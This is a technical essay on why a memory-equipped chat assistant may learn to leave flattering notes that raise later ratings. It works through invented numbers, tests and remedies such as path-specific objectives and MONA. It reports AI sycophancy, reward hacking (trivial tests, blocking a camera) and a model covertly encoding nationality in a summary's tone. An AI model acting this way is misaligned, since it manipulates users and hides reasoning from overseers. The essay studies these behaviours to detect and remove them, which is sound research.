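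A model can learn long-term goals even if training rewards only what happens within a short episode. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, but the model learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, in which case training doesn't correct the mistake. An assistant trained on Monday's and Friday's ratings separately could likewise learn a general goal of being liked, and then leave flattering notes because they will help it be liked later. The diagram can't rule this out, because it represents what training rewards and not what the model learns.

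## The diagram with numbers

The graph shows which incentives are possible, but we need numbers to work out how large they are and how much credit Friday's rating must receive before a flattering note is worth writing. The numbers here are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The invented numbers

In each conversation the assistant is either plain or ingratiating. If it is ingratiating, it praises the business plan and promises to be supportive, and this leaves a note such as "likes to be agreed with". If it is plain, it does neither and leaves no such note. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the assistant is ingratiating in conversation $t$ and 0 if it is plain. The chance of a thumbs-up is

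$$P(\text{thumbs-up in conversation } t) = 0.70 - 0.02\,a_t + 0.20\,a_{t-1}.$$

The first store is empty, so $a_0 = 0$. A note lasts for only one conversation. The reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else, so the expected reward equals the chance of a thumbs-up.

The 0.02 stands for the user's mild irritation at being flattered. The 0.20 covers everything between Friday's memory read and Friday's rating. The diagram has no direct arrow from the store to the feedback, so this benefit must come through Friday's replies. For instance, the model reads the note and opens with the parts of the plan it can agree with. In the example, it does this whether or not it also flatters the user again.

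The 0.70 is best read as the share of user-rated conversations that got a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, calls this the thumbs positivity rate. The 0.70 is very unlikely to be a share of all replies, since users gave a heart to only about one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's messages.

The prisoner's dilemma game that Krueger and colleagues used has the same form, except that cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half of the later gain, while being ingratiating here lowers it by only a tenth of the later gain.

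Two conversations can go in four ways:

| Monday | Friday | Expected $R_1$ | Expected $R_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Plain | Ingratiating | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| Ingratiating | Plain | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Ingratiating | Ingratiating | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.56 |

### Crediting Monday's replies

Under per-conversation reward, plain gives a higher reward than the alternative on Monday, 0.70 against 0.68. It also gives a higher reward on Friday, 0.70 against 0.68 if the store is empty and 0.90 against 0.88 if the store holds the note. An assistant that maximizes reward in each conversation separately therefore chooses plain both times and gets a total reward of 1.40, although 1.58 was possible.

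If the developer credits Monday's replies with both rewards, the assistant does best by being ingratiating on Monday and plain on Friday. Being ingratiating on Monday lowers that day's reward by 0.02 but raises Friday's by 0.20. Doing it again on Friday would lower Friday's reward by 0.02 with no later gain, because the example ends there.

Now give Friday's reward a weight $g$. With Friday plain, an ingratiating Monday earns $0.68 + 0.90g$ and a plain one earns $0.70 + 0.70g$. The first is larger when

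$$0.20\,g > 0.02, \quad\text{that is, when } g > 0.10.$$

Late feedback has a similar threshold. Suppose the app asks some users about Monday's conversation only after Friday's, and a share $q$ of Monday's ratings reflect Friday's conversation instead. A plain Monday earns 0.70 whenever the app asks. An ingratiating Monday earns

$$(1-q)\times 0.68 + q \times 0.90 = 0.68 + 0.22\,q,$$

which exceeds 0.70 when $q > 1/11$, or about 9%. This is slightly below 10% because a late rating brings in Friday's gain and also drops Monday's cost. So with these numbers, a developer who never meant to reward anything beyond Monday would start doing so once one user in eleven answered with Friday in mind.

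If the product writes nothing to memory, the 0.20 disappears. Being ingratiating on Monday then earns 1.38 over the two conversations, compared with 1.40 for being plain, and being plain earns more at any weight $g$.

### The control incentive on Friday's store

We can also use these numbers to compute the control incentive on $M_2$ directly from its definition. As before, $A_1$ is the only decision, and Friday's policy is fixed, here at plain.

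Take the summed reward first. The only optimal policy is to be ingratiating on Monday, which gives an expected total of 1.58. The alternative decision, $d$, is to be plain, and it would have left Friday's store without the note. The definition now combines the two. Monday's conversation stays ingratiating and still earns 0.68, but Friday's store is the one that a plain Monday would have left, so Friday earns 0.70:

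$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] = 0.68 + 0.90 = 1.58, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{M_{2,d}}\,] = 0.68 + 0.70 = 1.38.$$

The two differ by 0.20, so there is a control incentive on the store. With $R_1$ alone, the optimal policy is plain and the alternative is ingratiating. Using the store that contains the note instead leaves Monday's expected reward at 0.70, so there is no control incentive.

Carey and colleagues point out that the definition matches the natural indirect effect from causal inference, which is the part of a decision's effect that passes through one chosen variable. Switching Monday from plain to ingratiating raises the two-day total by 0.18. The effect through Monday's rating is −0.02, and the effect through the store is +0.20.

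The control incentive exists even at weights too low to change what the assistant does. At $g = 0.05$ the optimal policy is still plain, with an expected reward of $0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.735$. With the store that an ingratiating Monday would have left, it would be 0.745. These values differ, so the definition is satisfied at this weight, as it is at any weight above zero. For $g$ between 0 and 0.10, having the note would increase expected reward, but getting it would lose more reward than it adds.

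The value of control is different again, at only 0.02. If the agent could set Friday's store directly, it would be plain on both days, still place the note there and earn 1.60, compared with the 1.58 it can already reach. The difference is small because the agent can already produce the note with little loss of reward, so a small value of control doesn't mean that the control incentive is small.

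### Training one policy and choosing between models

Suppose now that one model handles every conversation and is ingratiating with probability $p$ each time, whatever it reads. Over a long series of conversations, its average reward is

$$J(p) = 0.70 - 0.02\,p + 0.20\,p = 0.70 + 0.18\,p.$$

The slope is +0.18, so average reward is highest when the model is always ingratiating. A per-conversation policy gradient compares only the two kinds of reply within a conversation, which gives a slope of −0.02. It therefore pushes $p$ towards 0, where the average reward is lowest.

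A developer who compares whole models sees the full effect if each user stays with one model and the test runs past the first conversation. In the long run, the ingratiating model scores 0.88 and the plain one 0.70. If stores start empty, the ingratiating model scores only 0.68 in the first conversation, but it averages 0.78 over the first two. If the product was ingratiating before the test, every store starts with a note, and the plain model scores higher in the first conversation, 0.90 to 0.88, before falling behind.

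In the live test of Meta's heart-trained models, Han and colleagues assigned users rather than single conversations to the versions. The rise in hearts therefore includes any effect that one chat had on a later one, and the test could not separate this from the immediate effect.

If the developer instead picks one of the two models at random for each conversation, and both use the same store, half of each model's conversations begin with a note. The plain model then averages a rating of $0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80$ and the ingratiating one 0.78. The difference is exactly the 0.02 by which being ingratiating lowers the current conversation's rating. The developer may be puzzled that ratings averaged 0.79 during the test but fall to 0.70 once the plain model handles every conversation.

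The randomisation has to be fairly thorough. Suppose a user gets the same model as last time with probability $k$, and each model handles half of all conversations. The ingratiating model earns $0.68 + 0.20k$ and the plain one $0.90 - 0.20k$, so the ingratiating model earns more when $k > 0.55$. Under strict alternation ($k = 0$), the plain model always reads the ingratiating model's notes and earns 0.90 against 0.68, which greatly exaggerates its advantage.

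### The cases together

In the last column, $c$ is the immediate loss from being ingratiating (0.02 in the example) and $b$ is the later gain from the note (0.20). The conditions assume that $b$ is positive.

| Case | Plain | Ingratiating | Ingratiating wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday credited with $R_1$ only | 0.70 | 0.68 | $c < 0$ |
| Both rewards summed, Friday plain | 1.40 | 1.58 | $b > c$ |
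| Friday's reward weighted by $g$ | $0.70 + 0.70g$ | $0.68 + 0.90g$ | $g > c/b$, here 0.10 |
| Share $q$ of Monday's ratings reflect Friday | 0.70 | $0.68 + 0.22q$ | $q > c/(b+c)$, here 1/11 |
| Both rewards summed, memory writes cut | 1.40 | 1.38 | $c < 0$ |
| Per-conversation policy gradient | Favoured (slope −0.02) | | $c < 0$ |
| Gradient of average reward | | Favoured (slope +0.18) | $b > c$ |
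| Model selection, users fixed to one model | 0.70 | 0.88 | $b > c$ |
| Model selection, random model each conversation | 0.80 | 0.78 | $c < 0$ |
| Model selection, same model again with probability $k$ | $0.90 - 0.20k$ | $0.68 + 0.20k$ | $k > 1/2 + c/(2b)$, here 0.55 |

### Changing the 0.02 and the 0.20

In the cases marked $c < 0$, plain does better only because being ingratiating causes an immediate loss, and the size of the later gain makes no difference. The other results depend on how the loss compares with the gain.

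| Cost now, $c$ | Benefit later, $b$ | Per-conversation reward | Threshold for $g$ | Threshold for $q$ | Users fixed to one model, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | Plain, 0.70 to 0.68 | 0.10 | 1/11 | Ingratiating, 0.88 to 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Plain, 0.70 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 1/3 | Ingratiating, 0.80 to 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Plain, 0.70 to 0.68 | None up to 1 | 2/3 | Plain, 0.70 to 0.69 |
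| 0 | 0.20 | Tie at 0.70 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 | Ingratiating, 0.90 to 0.70 |
| −0.02 | 0.20 | Ingratiating, 0.72 to 0.70 | Wins even at 0 | Wins even at 0 | Ingratiating, 0.92 to 0.70 |

Krueger and colleagues classify versions of their game in the same way. They call the incentives opposed if cooperating lowers the current reward, orthogonal if it has no effect on that reward, and compatible if it raises the reward. The example has opposed incentives, which may make per-conversation reward look better than it is. In the last row, where the incentives are compatible, ingratiating earns the most reward even under per-conversation reward, with or without memory writes. Per-conversation reward still creates no control incentive on the store, but the user gets the flattery and the note anyway.

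Some evidence suggests that the last row is closer to the truth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its responses 9% higher. But the other version was told to find fault, so it was harsher than the plain assistant here, and the gap between flattery and ordinary helpfulness could well be smaller.

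*Who's in Charge?*, the Claude study, found a similar pattern. Rated conversations in which the assistant risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. But the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply.

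Training depends on the reward the developer uses, which may not be the user's raw thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The same study took 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 answers to each and used a standard preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons between responses) to pick the best. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. If that holds for flattery too, the difference in immediate reward between flattering and not flattering is close to zero, as in the fourth row. Immediate reward would then favor neither, and even slight credit for later reward could determine which one training favors.

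Much less is known about the 0.20. *Recalling Too Well* tested three memory systems with five model families and found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher than when the model had the earlier conversation in its context. The paper attributes this mainly to the step that extracts notes, which tends to keep a user's misconception and drop the correction that followed. This supports the part of the path from the note to Friday's replies, but it doesn't show how users would rate those replies, so even the sign of $b$ is uncertain.

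### What the example leaves out

A real note can stay in the store for months. If Monday's note raises the rating in each of the next ten conversations, and each of those ratings counts with weight $g$, the threshold for $g$ falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

**The user state.** In the example, Monday's conversation affects Friday's only through the store. Suppose that being ingratiating on Monday also leaves the user warmer, which adds 0.05 to Friday's chance of a thumbs-up. With both rewards summed and memory writes cut, the assistant earns $0.68 + 0.75 = 1.43$ for being ingratiating on Monday and 1.40 for being plain. Cutting the writes therefore no longer makes being plain the higher-reward choice unless $g$ is below 0.40.

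Cheng and colleagues found signs of such an effect. In the live chats, people trusted the agreeable version more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. But they answered right after the chat, before they could find out how the advice worked out. The rated Claude conversations in which users had acted on distorting advice, often with signs of regret, scored well below average. If lost trust from flattery eventually lowers the assistant's rating by more than 0.18, plain is also better in the long-run comparison, even with users fixed to one model.

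**Notes that change the best reply.** The example adds the 0.20 whether Friday's assistant is plain or ingratiating. But "likes to be agreed with" may help only an assistant that goes on to agree. Suppose the 0.20 applies only if the assistant is ingratiating on Friday too. For a model that is ingratiating with probability $p$ whatever it reads, plain replies now earn 0.70 and ingratiating ones earn $0.68 + 0.20p$ on average. The slope that a per-conversation policy gradient sees is therefore

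$$-0.02 + 0.20\,p,$$

which is positive once $p$ exceeds 0.10. A model that starts out ingratiating less than a tenth of the time becomes plain. One that starts above a tenth becomes ingratiating in every conversation, even though the developer never credits Monday's replies with Friday's rating. Each update only teaches the model to suit the notes it finds, and the model's own earlier flattery put them there.

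## Testing a real assistant for the incentive, and removing it

In the last example, flattery spread because the model kept adapting to its own notes, even though Friday's rating never counted towards Monday's replies. A developer who finds flattering notes in users' memory stores therefore can't tell from the notes alone whether training favoured them for their later effects. Three experiments can help the developer find out: retraining the assistant with notes that don't last, hiding notes from the finished assistant, and comparing two ways of running an A/B test.

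### Retraining with notes that don't last

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left once it has had time to learn about the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

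By the same reasoning, if training favours the note "likes to be agreed with" because of Friday's rating, it should stop favouring the note once notes no longer carry over to Friday's conversation. But the system needs a chance to adapt. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning the same way, with a training process that adapts and a frozen policy that doesn't. Wiping a deployed assistant's memory stores for a week would therefore test very little, and the developer has to retrain the model with the wiping in place.

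1. Start two training runs from the same model, with the same simulated users and the same reward code.
2. In one run, let each store carry over between conversations. In the other, wipe it after every conversation or give it to a different user.
3. Compare what the finished models say and write in users' first conversations. Every store is empty at that point, so the models have read the same thing.
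4. Repeat with several random seeds, because even two identical runs will differ somewhat.

The test should use simulated users because exchanging real people's stores would give their private information to strangers. Testers can also make simulated users forget Monday, which lets them test the route through the user state separately.

The experiment tests whether changing the rule that produces $M_2$ changes Monday's policy. The table shows the expected result for the worked example's plain and ingratiating assistants when Friday's replies are plain.

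| What counts towards Monday's replies | Store carries over | Store wiped |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | Plain | Plain |
| $R_1 + R_2$ | Ingratiating | Plain |
| $R_1 + 0.05R_2$ | Plain | Plain |
| $R_1 + 0.05R_2$, and a bonus of 0.015 for ingratiating replies on Monday | Ingratiating | Plain |

The third row has a control incentive, but the experiment doesn't detect it because the later gain (0.01) is smaller than the immediate loss (0.02). The bonus in the fourth row reduces that loss to 0.005, so the two runs differ. If Friday's rating didn't count, both runs would stay plain even with the same bonus. A null result is therefore worth following up with a few bonuses of different sizes.

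The experiment can also give a false alarm. Suppose the note helps only if Friday's reply is ingratiating too, and the model starts out ingratiating 30% of the time. Under per-conversation reward, it becomes ingratiating in every conversation if stores carry over and plain if they don't. The model has learned a habit from reading notes that has spread to first conversations.

Exchanging stores between users avoids this error, because the model still has notes to read and develops the habit in both runs. But the exchanged notes describe the wrong person, so a capable model would learn to ignore them. A better comparison starts each Friday conversation with the store that a frozen copy of the original model left after talking to the same simulated user. These notes describe the right person, but the model in training can't affect them.

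A reward model adds another complication. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with the redesigned content recommender, which is rewarded for the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If the developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how posts influence people changes the predictions and therefore what the recommender learns to show. The original diagram has no path for this effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if the rules behind the chance and utility nodes don't depend on other rules in the system. For the chat assistant, the developer can do the experiment once with a fixed reward model and once with one that is refitted in each run. If the difference appears only with refitting, it comes through the reward model.

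### Hiding memory at random

The second experiment uses the finished assistant. In a small random share of conversations, the developer stops the assistant from reading its memory, without changing what is stored, and compares replies and ratings with those in other conversations. This measures the arrow $C_2 \to A_2$ and, through the ratings, the route from $A_2$ to $F_2$. In the worked example, hiding the flattering note would lower the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.90 to 0.70.

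Users may notice that the assistant has forgotten their name and rate it lower, but this is less likely if the developer hides only one note at a time. A conversation without memory also leaves different notes behind, so the developer should count only the first such conversation for each user. The incentive to write a particular note depends on how that note compares with the one the assistant would otherwise have left. To measure this incentive, the developer should sometimes replace "likes to be agreed with" with "wants reasons with criticism" instead of just removing it.

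Researchers have made the first half of this measurement outside deployed products. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

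| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. *Recalling Too Well* similarly found more sycophancy with extracted notes than with the original conversation. But Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise, which they suspect mattered more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. Agreement didn't vary significantly with how well a model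 understood the student's personality. If the presence of a profile matters more than what it contains, an assistant has little to gain from leaving one note instead of another.

The content of a note does matter, though, when it bears directly on the question. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% and whose sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. In the main benchmark, where the memory came up naturally in earlier dialogue, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also did worse when it had the full dialogue. Its accuracy on factual questions fell from 49.12% to 30.62%.

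*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 sets of stored memories, each paired with a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of them. The researchers had searched for combinations that made models fail, so this figure doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Some of the answers might also have been sycophantic without the memories. In another 200 cases, where the memories had nothing to do with the question, the median failure rate was 53%. Hiding a note may therefore change replies on subjects that seem unrelated to it.

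None of these three studies measured whether users liked the altered replies better, so the size of the later gain, 0.20 in the example, remains unknown. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a consistently agreeable chatbot 9% higher than a consistently critical one. If a memory profile switches a third of replies from critical to agreeable, as with Claude Sonnet 4, a crude guess is that ratings would rise by about 3%. The two studies used different people, models and questions, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, but it suggests that 0.20 may be far too high.

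### Assigning models by user and by conversation

The third experiment needs two candidate models and two groups of users. In the first group, each user keeps one randomly chosen model for several weeks. In the second, the product picks a model at random for every conversation, and both models share the user's memory store. The developer calculates the difference between the two models' ratings in each group, then subtracts the second group's difference from the first group's.

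In the worked example, the ingratiating model leads by 0.18 when users keep one model (0.88 to 0.70) and trails by 0.02 when they don't (0.78 to 0.80). The difference is 0.20, which equals the later gain from the note. This difference covers every route from Monday's replies to Friday's rating, including the user's own memory. If flattery also left users warmer, adding 0.05 to Friday's rating, the difference would be 0.25. Repeating the experiment with memory writes off would then give 0.05, the part that comes through the user.

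The subtraction is less accurate when a note suits one model better than the other. If the note helps only ingratiating replies, the leads are 0.18 and 0.08, and their difference is 0.10, half the note's benefit to the ingratiating model. Users leaving can also distort the result, because a model that drives away its critics will get good ratings from those who remain. If both candidates leave the same kind of note, the experiment can't detect that note's effect.

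### Why behaviour and incentive can come apart

None of the three experiments establishes an incentive by itself. Hiding memory and reassigning models measure how notes affect replies and ratings, but whether anything rewards the assistant for these effects depends on the training code and on how the developer chooses between models. Retraining comes closest, but it can miss a weak incentive or make a habit look like one. A convincing case would combine a difference between the retraining runs, a later gain in ratings, and a step in the developer's process that credits that gain to the earlier reply.

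Flattering notes can also appear as a side effect, without any incentive to leave them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls part of the world stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares this with computer security, where making people type out a command before they delete a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who means to do damage. Removing an incentive addresses only deliberate harm. A memory system that records every promise of support isn't stable in this sense, because ordinary flattery is enough to fill it with bad notes.

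Habits are a second reason. If users reward flattery on the spot, per-conversation training produces a flattering model, and its notes reflect that. The two retraining runs would then look alike, because users would still reward flattery within each conversation after the store was wiped. The third experiment would provide some evidence of this, because the flattering model would win even when the product picked a model at random for each conversation.

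The model may also have aims beyond its reward. Ward and colleagues' criterion for intention requires a path to the agent's own utility, which may differ from the reward. If the model has acquired the aim of being liked by users, the analyst has to draw that aim as the utility, which restores the path from Monday's note. Retraining may not reveal such an aim if the original model already had it, since both runs start from that model. An easier check is to tell the finished model that its notes will be wiped. If it then writes fewer flattering notes, the policy itself is adapting to what its notes can do, without any retraining. If nothing changes, the model may not have treated the message as true.

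An incentive can also fail to produce the behaviour. *MONA* describes training a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, with a penalty for mentioning it. In one run, a sign error turned the penalty into a reward, but the model still didn't mention nationality. The paper suggests that the model was already disinclined to do so, which limited what it tried during training. Similarly, training can't reinforce a note that the model never writes.

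### Cutting the arrows

Blocking memory writes changes the product, so it stops both the incentive and the side effects through the memory store. The other remedies change only what training rewards, so notes still affect later conversations. Under every remedy, the user still remembers Monday's conversation, so the arrows from $A_1$ and $X_1$ to $H_2$ remain.

| Remedy | Arrows cut | Main cost |
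|---|---|---|
| Blocking writes | $W_1 \to M_2$ | The assistant forgets useful facts too |
| Separately trained writer | $R_2 \to G_1$ for the chat model | A second model with incentives of its own |
| Rating deadline | $H_2, A_2, X_2 \to F_1$ | Users rate advice before they know how it turned out |
| Path-specific objective | $A_1, X_1 \to W_1$, for scoring only | The developer has to estimate a store that never existed |
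| Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval | $R_2 \to G_1$, with an overseer's judgement in its place | The assistant learns only what the overseer can see the point of |

**Blocking writes** is the simplest remedy, and temporary chats already do it. A developer could block only some notes, for example by storing allergies but not how users like to be treated. The permitted notes would still influence what happens on Friday, and a filter might not catch "enjoyed the encouraging feedback on the business plan". Blocking may also discard more than necessary. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases where the model needed its memories to answer well, and found only a weak correlation between doing well on these and avoiding the failures. A model can apparently get better at ignoring harmful notes and still use good ones.

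**A separately trained writer** earns whatever reward the developer gives for good notes, so the chat model can go on earning only $R_1$. The chat model still influences the writer, which reads the transcript. Hiding the assistant's side of the transcript would remove the direct arrow, $A_1 \to W_1$, but the writer couldn't interpret replies like "yes, the second one", and the user's responses would still reflect what the assistant had said. The writer also needs a carefully chosen reward, because if it earns Friday's thumbs-up, it has the incentive that the developer removed from the chat model. Scoring it on the accuracy of its notes is safer, though extraction can go wrong even without the thumbs-up reward, as *Recalling Too Well* illustrates.

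**A rating deadline** should close Monday's rating when the user opens the next conversation, or after a fixed time if that comes first. A 24-hour limit isn't enough, because the user may return the same evening. In the worked example, the deadline reduces the share of ratings that reflect a later conversation to zero, below the threshold of one in eleven. But users who return quickly get less time to rate, so the ratings will under-represent their views.

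The larger drawback is the loss of hindsight. On Monday, the owner of the business plan doesn't yet know what investors will think of it, and Liang and colleagues found that ratings given before the outcome was known rewarded misleading advice. *MONA* discusses that work and takes the opposite side, arguing that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step plans and that other methods should deal with flattery in single replies. The simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues used look like a reasonable compromise for a chat assistant, as long as the simulation leaves out the assistant's next conversation.

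### Path-specific objectives

A developer may want to reward a later result, such as whether the business plan improved by Friday, but not want the assistant to achieve it by shaping the user's memory store. A path-specific objective rewards only the effects that travel along approved paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed it in 2022 for what they call delicate parts of the world, where a good state is hard to define and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Their main example is the preferences of a content recommender's users.

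Let $\bar{a}$ be a default way of replying on Monday. The objective scores the actual replies, $a$, as if they had left the store that the default would have left:

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,M_{2,\bar{a}}}.$$

This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the definition of a control incentive. In the worked example, with plain behaviour as the default and both rewards summed, ingratiating behaviour on Monday now scores $0.68 + 0.70 = 1.38$ and plain behaviour scores 1.40, so training favours plain behaviour. If flattery also leaves the user warmer, the scores are 1.43 and 1.40, and training favours ingratiating behaviour again. The developer would then have to treat the user state as delicate too.

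The researchers tested the idea on an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific agent, scored as if the person had stayed on the path, takes the long route. When the researchers made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route. An assistant trained like this would use a helpful note that it found in the memory store, but would have no incentive to plant one.

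The hard part is working out what the default would have led to. The paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state normally develops, or keeping that state fixed at its starting value. In the simulated news recommender, all three worked about equally well and added less than 15% to training time. Outside a simulator, experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step without further assumptions.

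The memory store is easier to handle than a person's preferences because it is software and can be reset, while a user can't. The developer can hold the store at its starting value by running some of Friday's conversations with the store as it was before Monday's chat, and scoring the assistant only on the ratings from those conversations. But an assistant scored this way also gets no credit for remembering the nut allergy.

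### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

*MONA*, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, can reward the allergy note. Training credits each action only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and an approval score, $r^A$:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. For the assistant, $r^I$ would be Monday's rating, and the overseer would also score what the assistant stored. An overseer can see why a nut allergy is worth recording and can give a low score to "likes to be agreed with". The note is now on a path to Monday's reward, but Friday's rating isn't. However, the assistant gains an incentive to make its notes look good to the overseer.

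The loan experiment closely parallels the memory problem, because the model first writes a summary and then decides from that summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used that tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

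In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The third experiment used a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, and the ordinary agent learned to block the camera and score twice. The MONA agent didn't, and it could get good results without cheating even when the approval scores were quite noisy.

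The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decision from the summary, the trained model learned to convey nationality covertly through the summary's tone. Developers who grade notes by letting a fixed model use them face a similar risk, because the writer can still learn what sways that model.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid task with a learned model. In the data released with the original paper, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer didn't cheat either, but it mostly failed at the task, behaving as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about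 a million in the original, so the low figure may reflect too little training more than a flaw in learned approval.

MONA's other drawback is that it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The original researchers mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved. That loss seems minor for memory notes, since a useful fact about a user is usually easy to recognise. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they thought monitoring was enough. They also stress that it does nothing to prevent flattery within a single reply. An assistant trained this way could still flatter a user to raise the current conversation's rating, and the user would remember it in later conversations.
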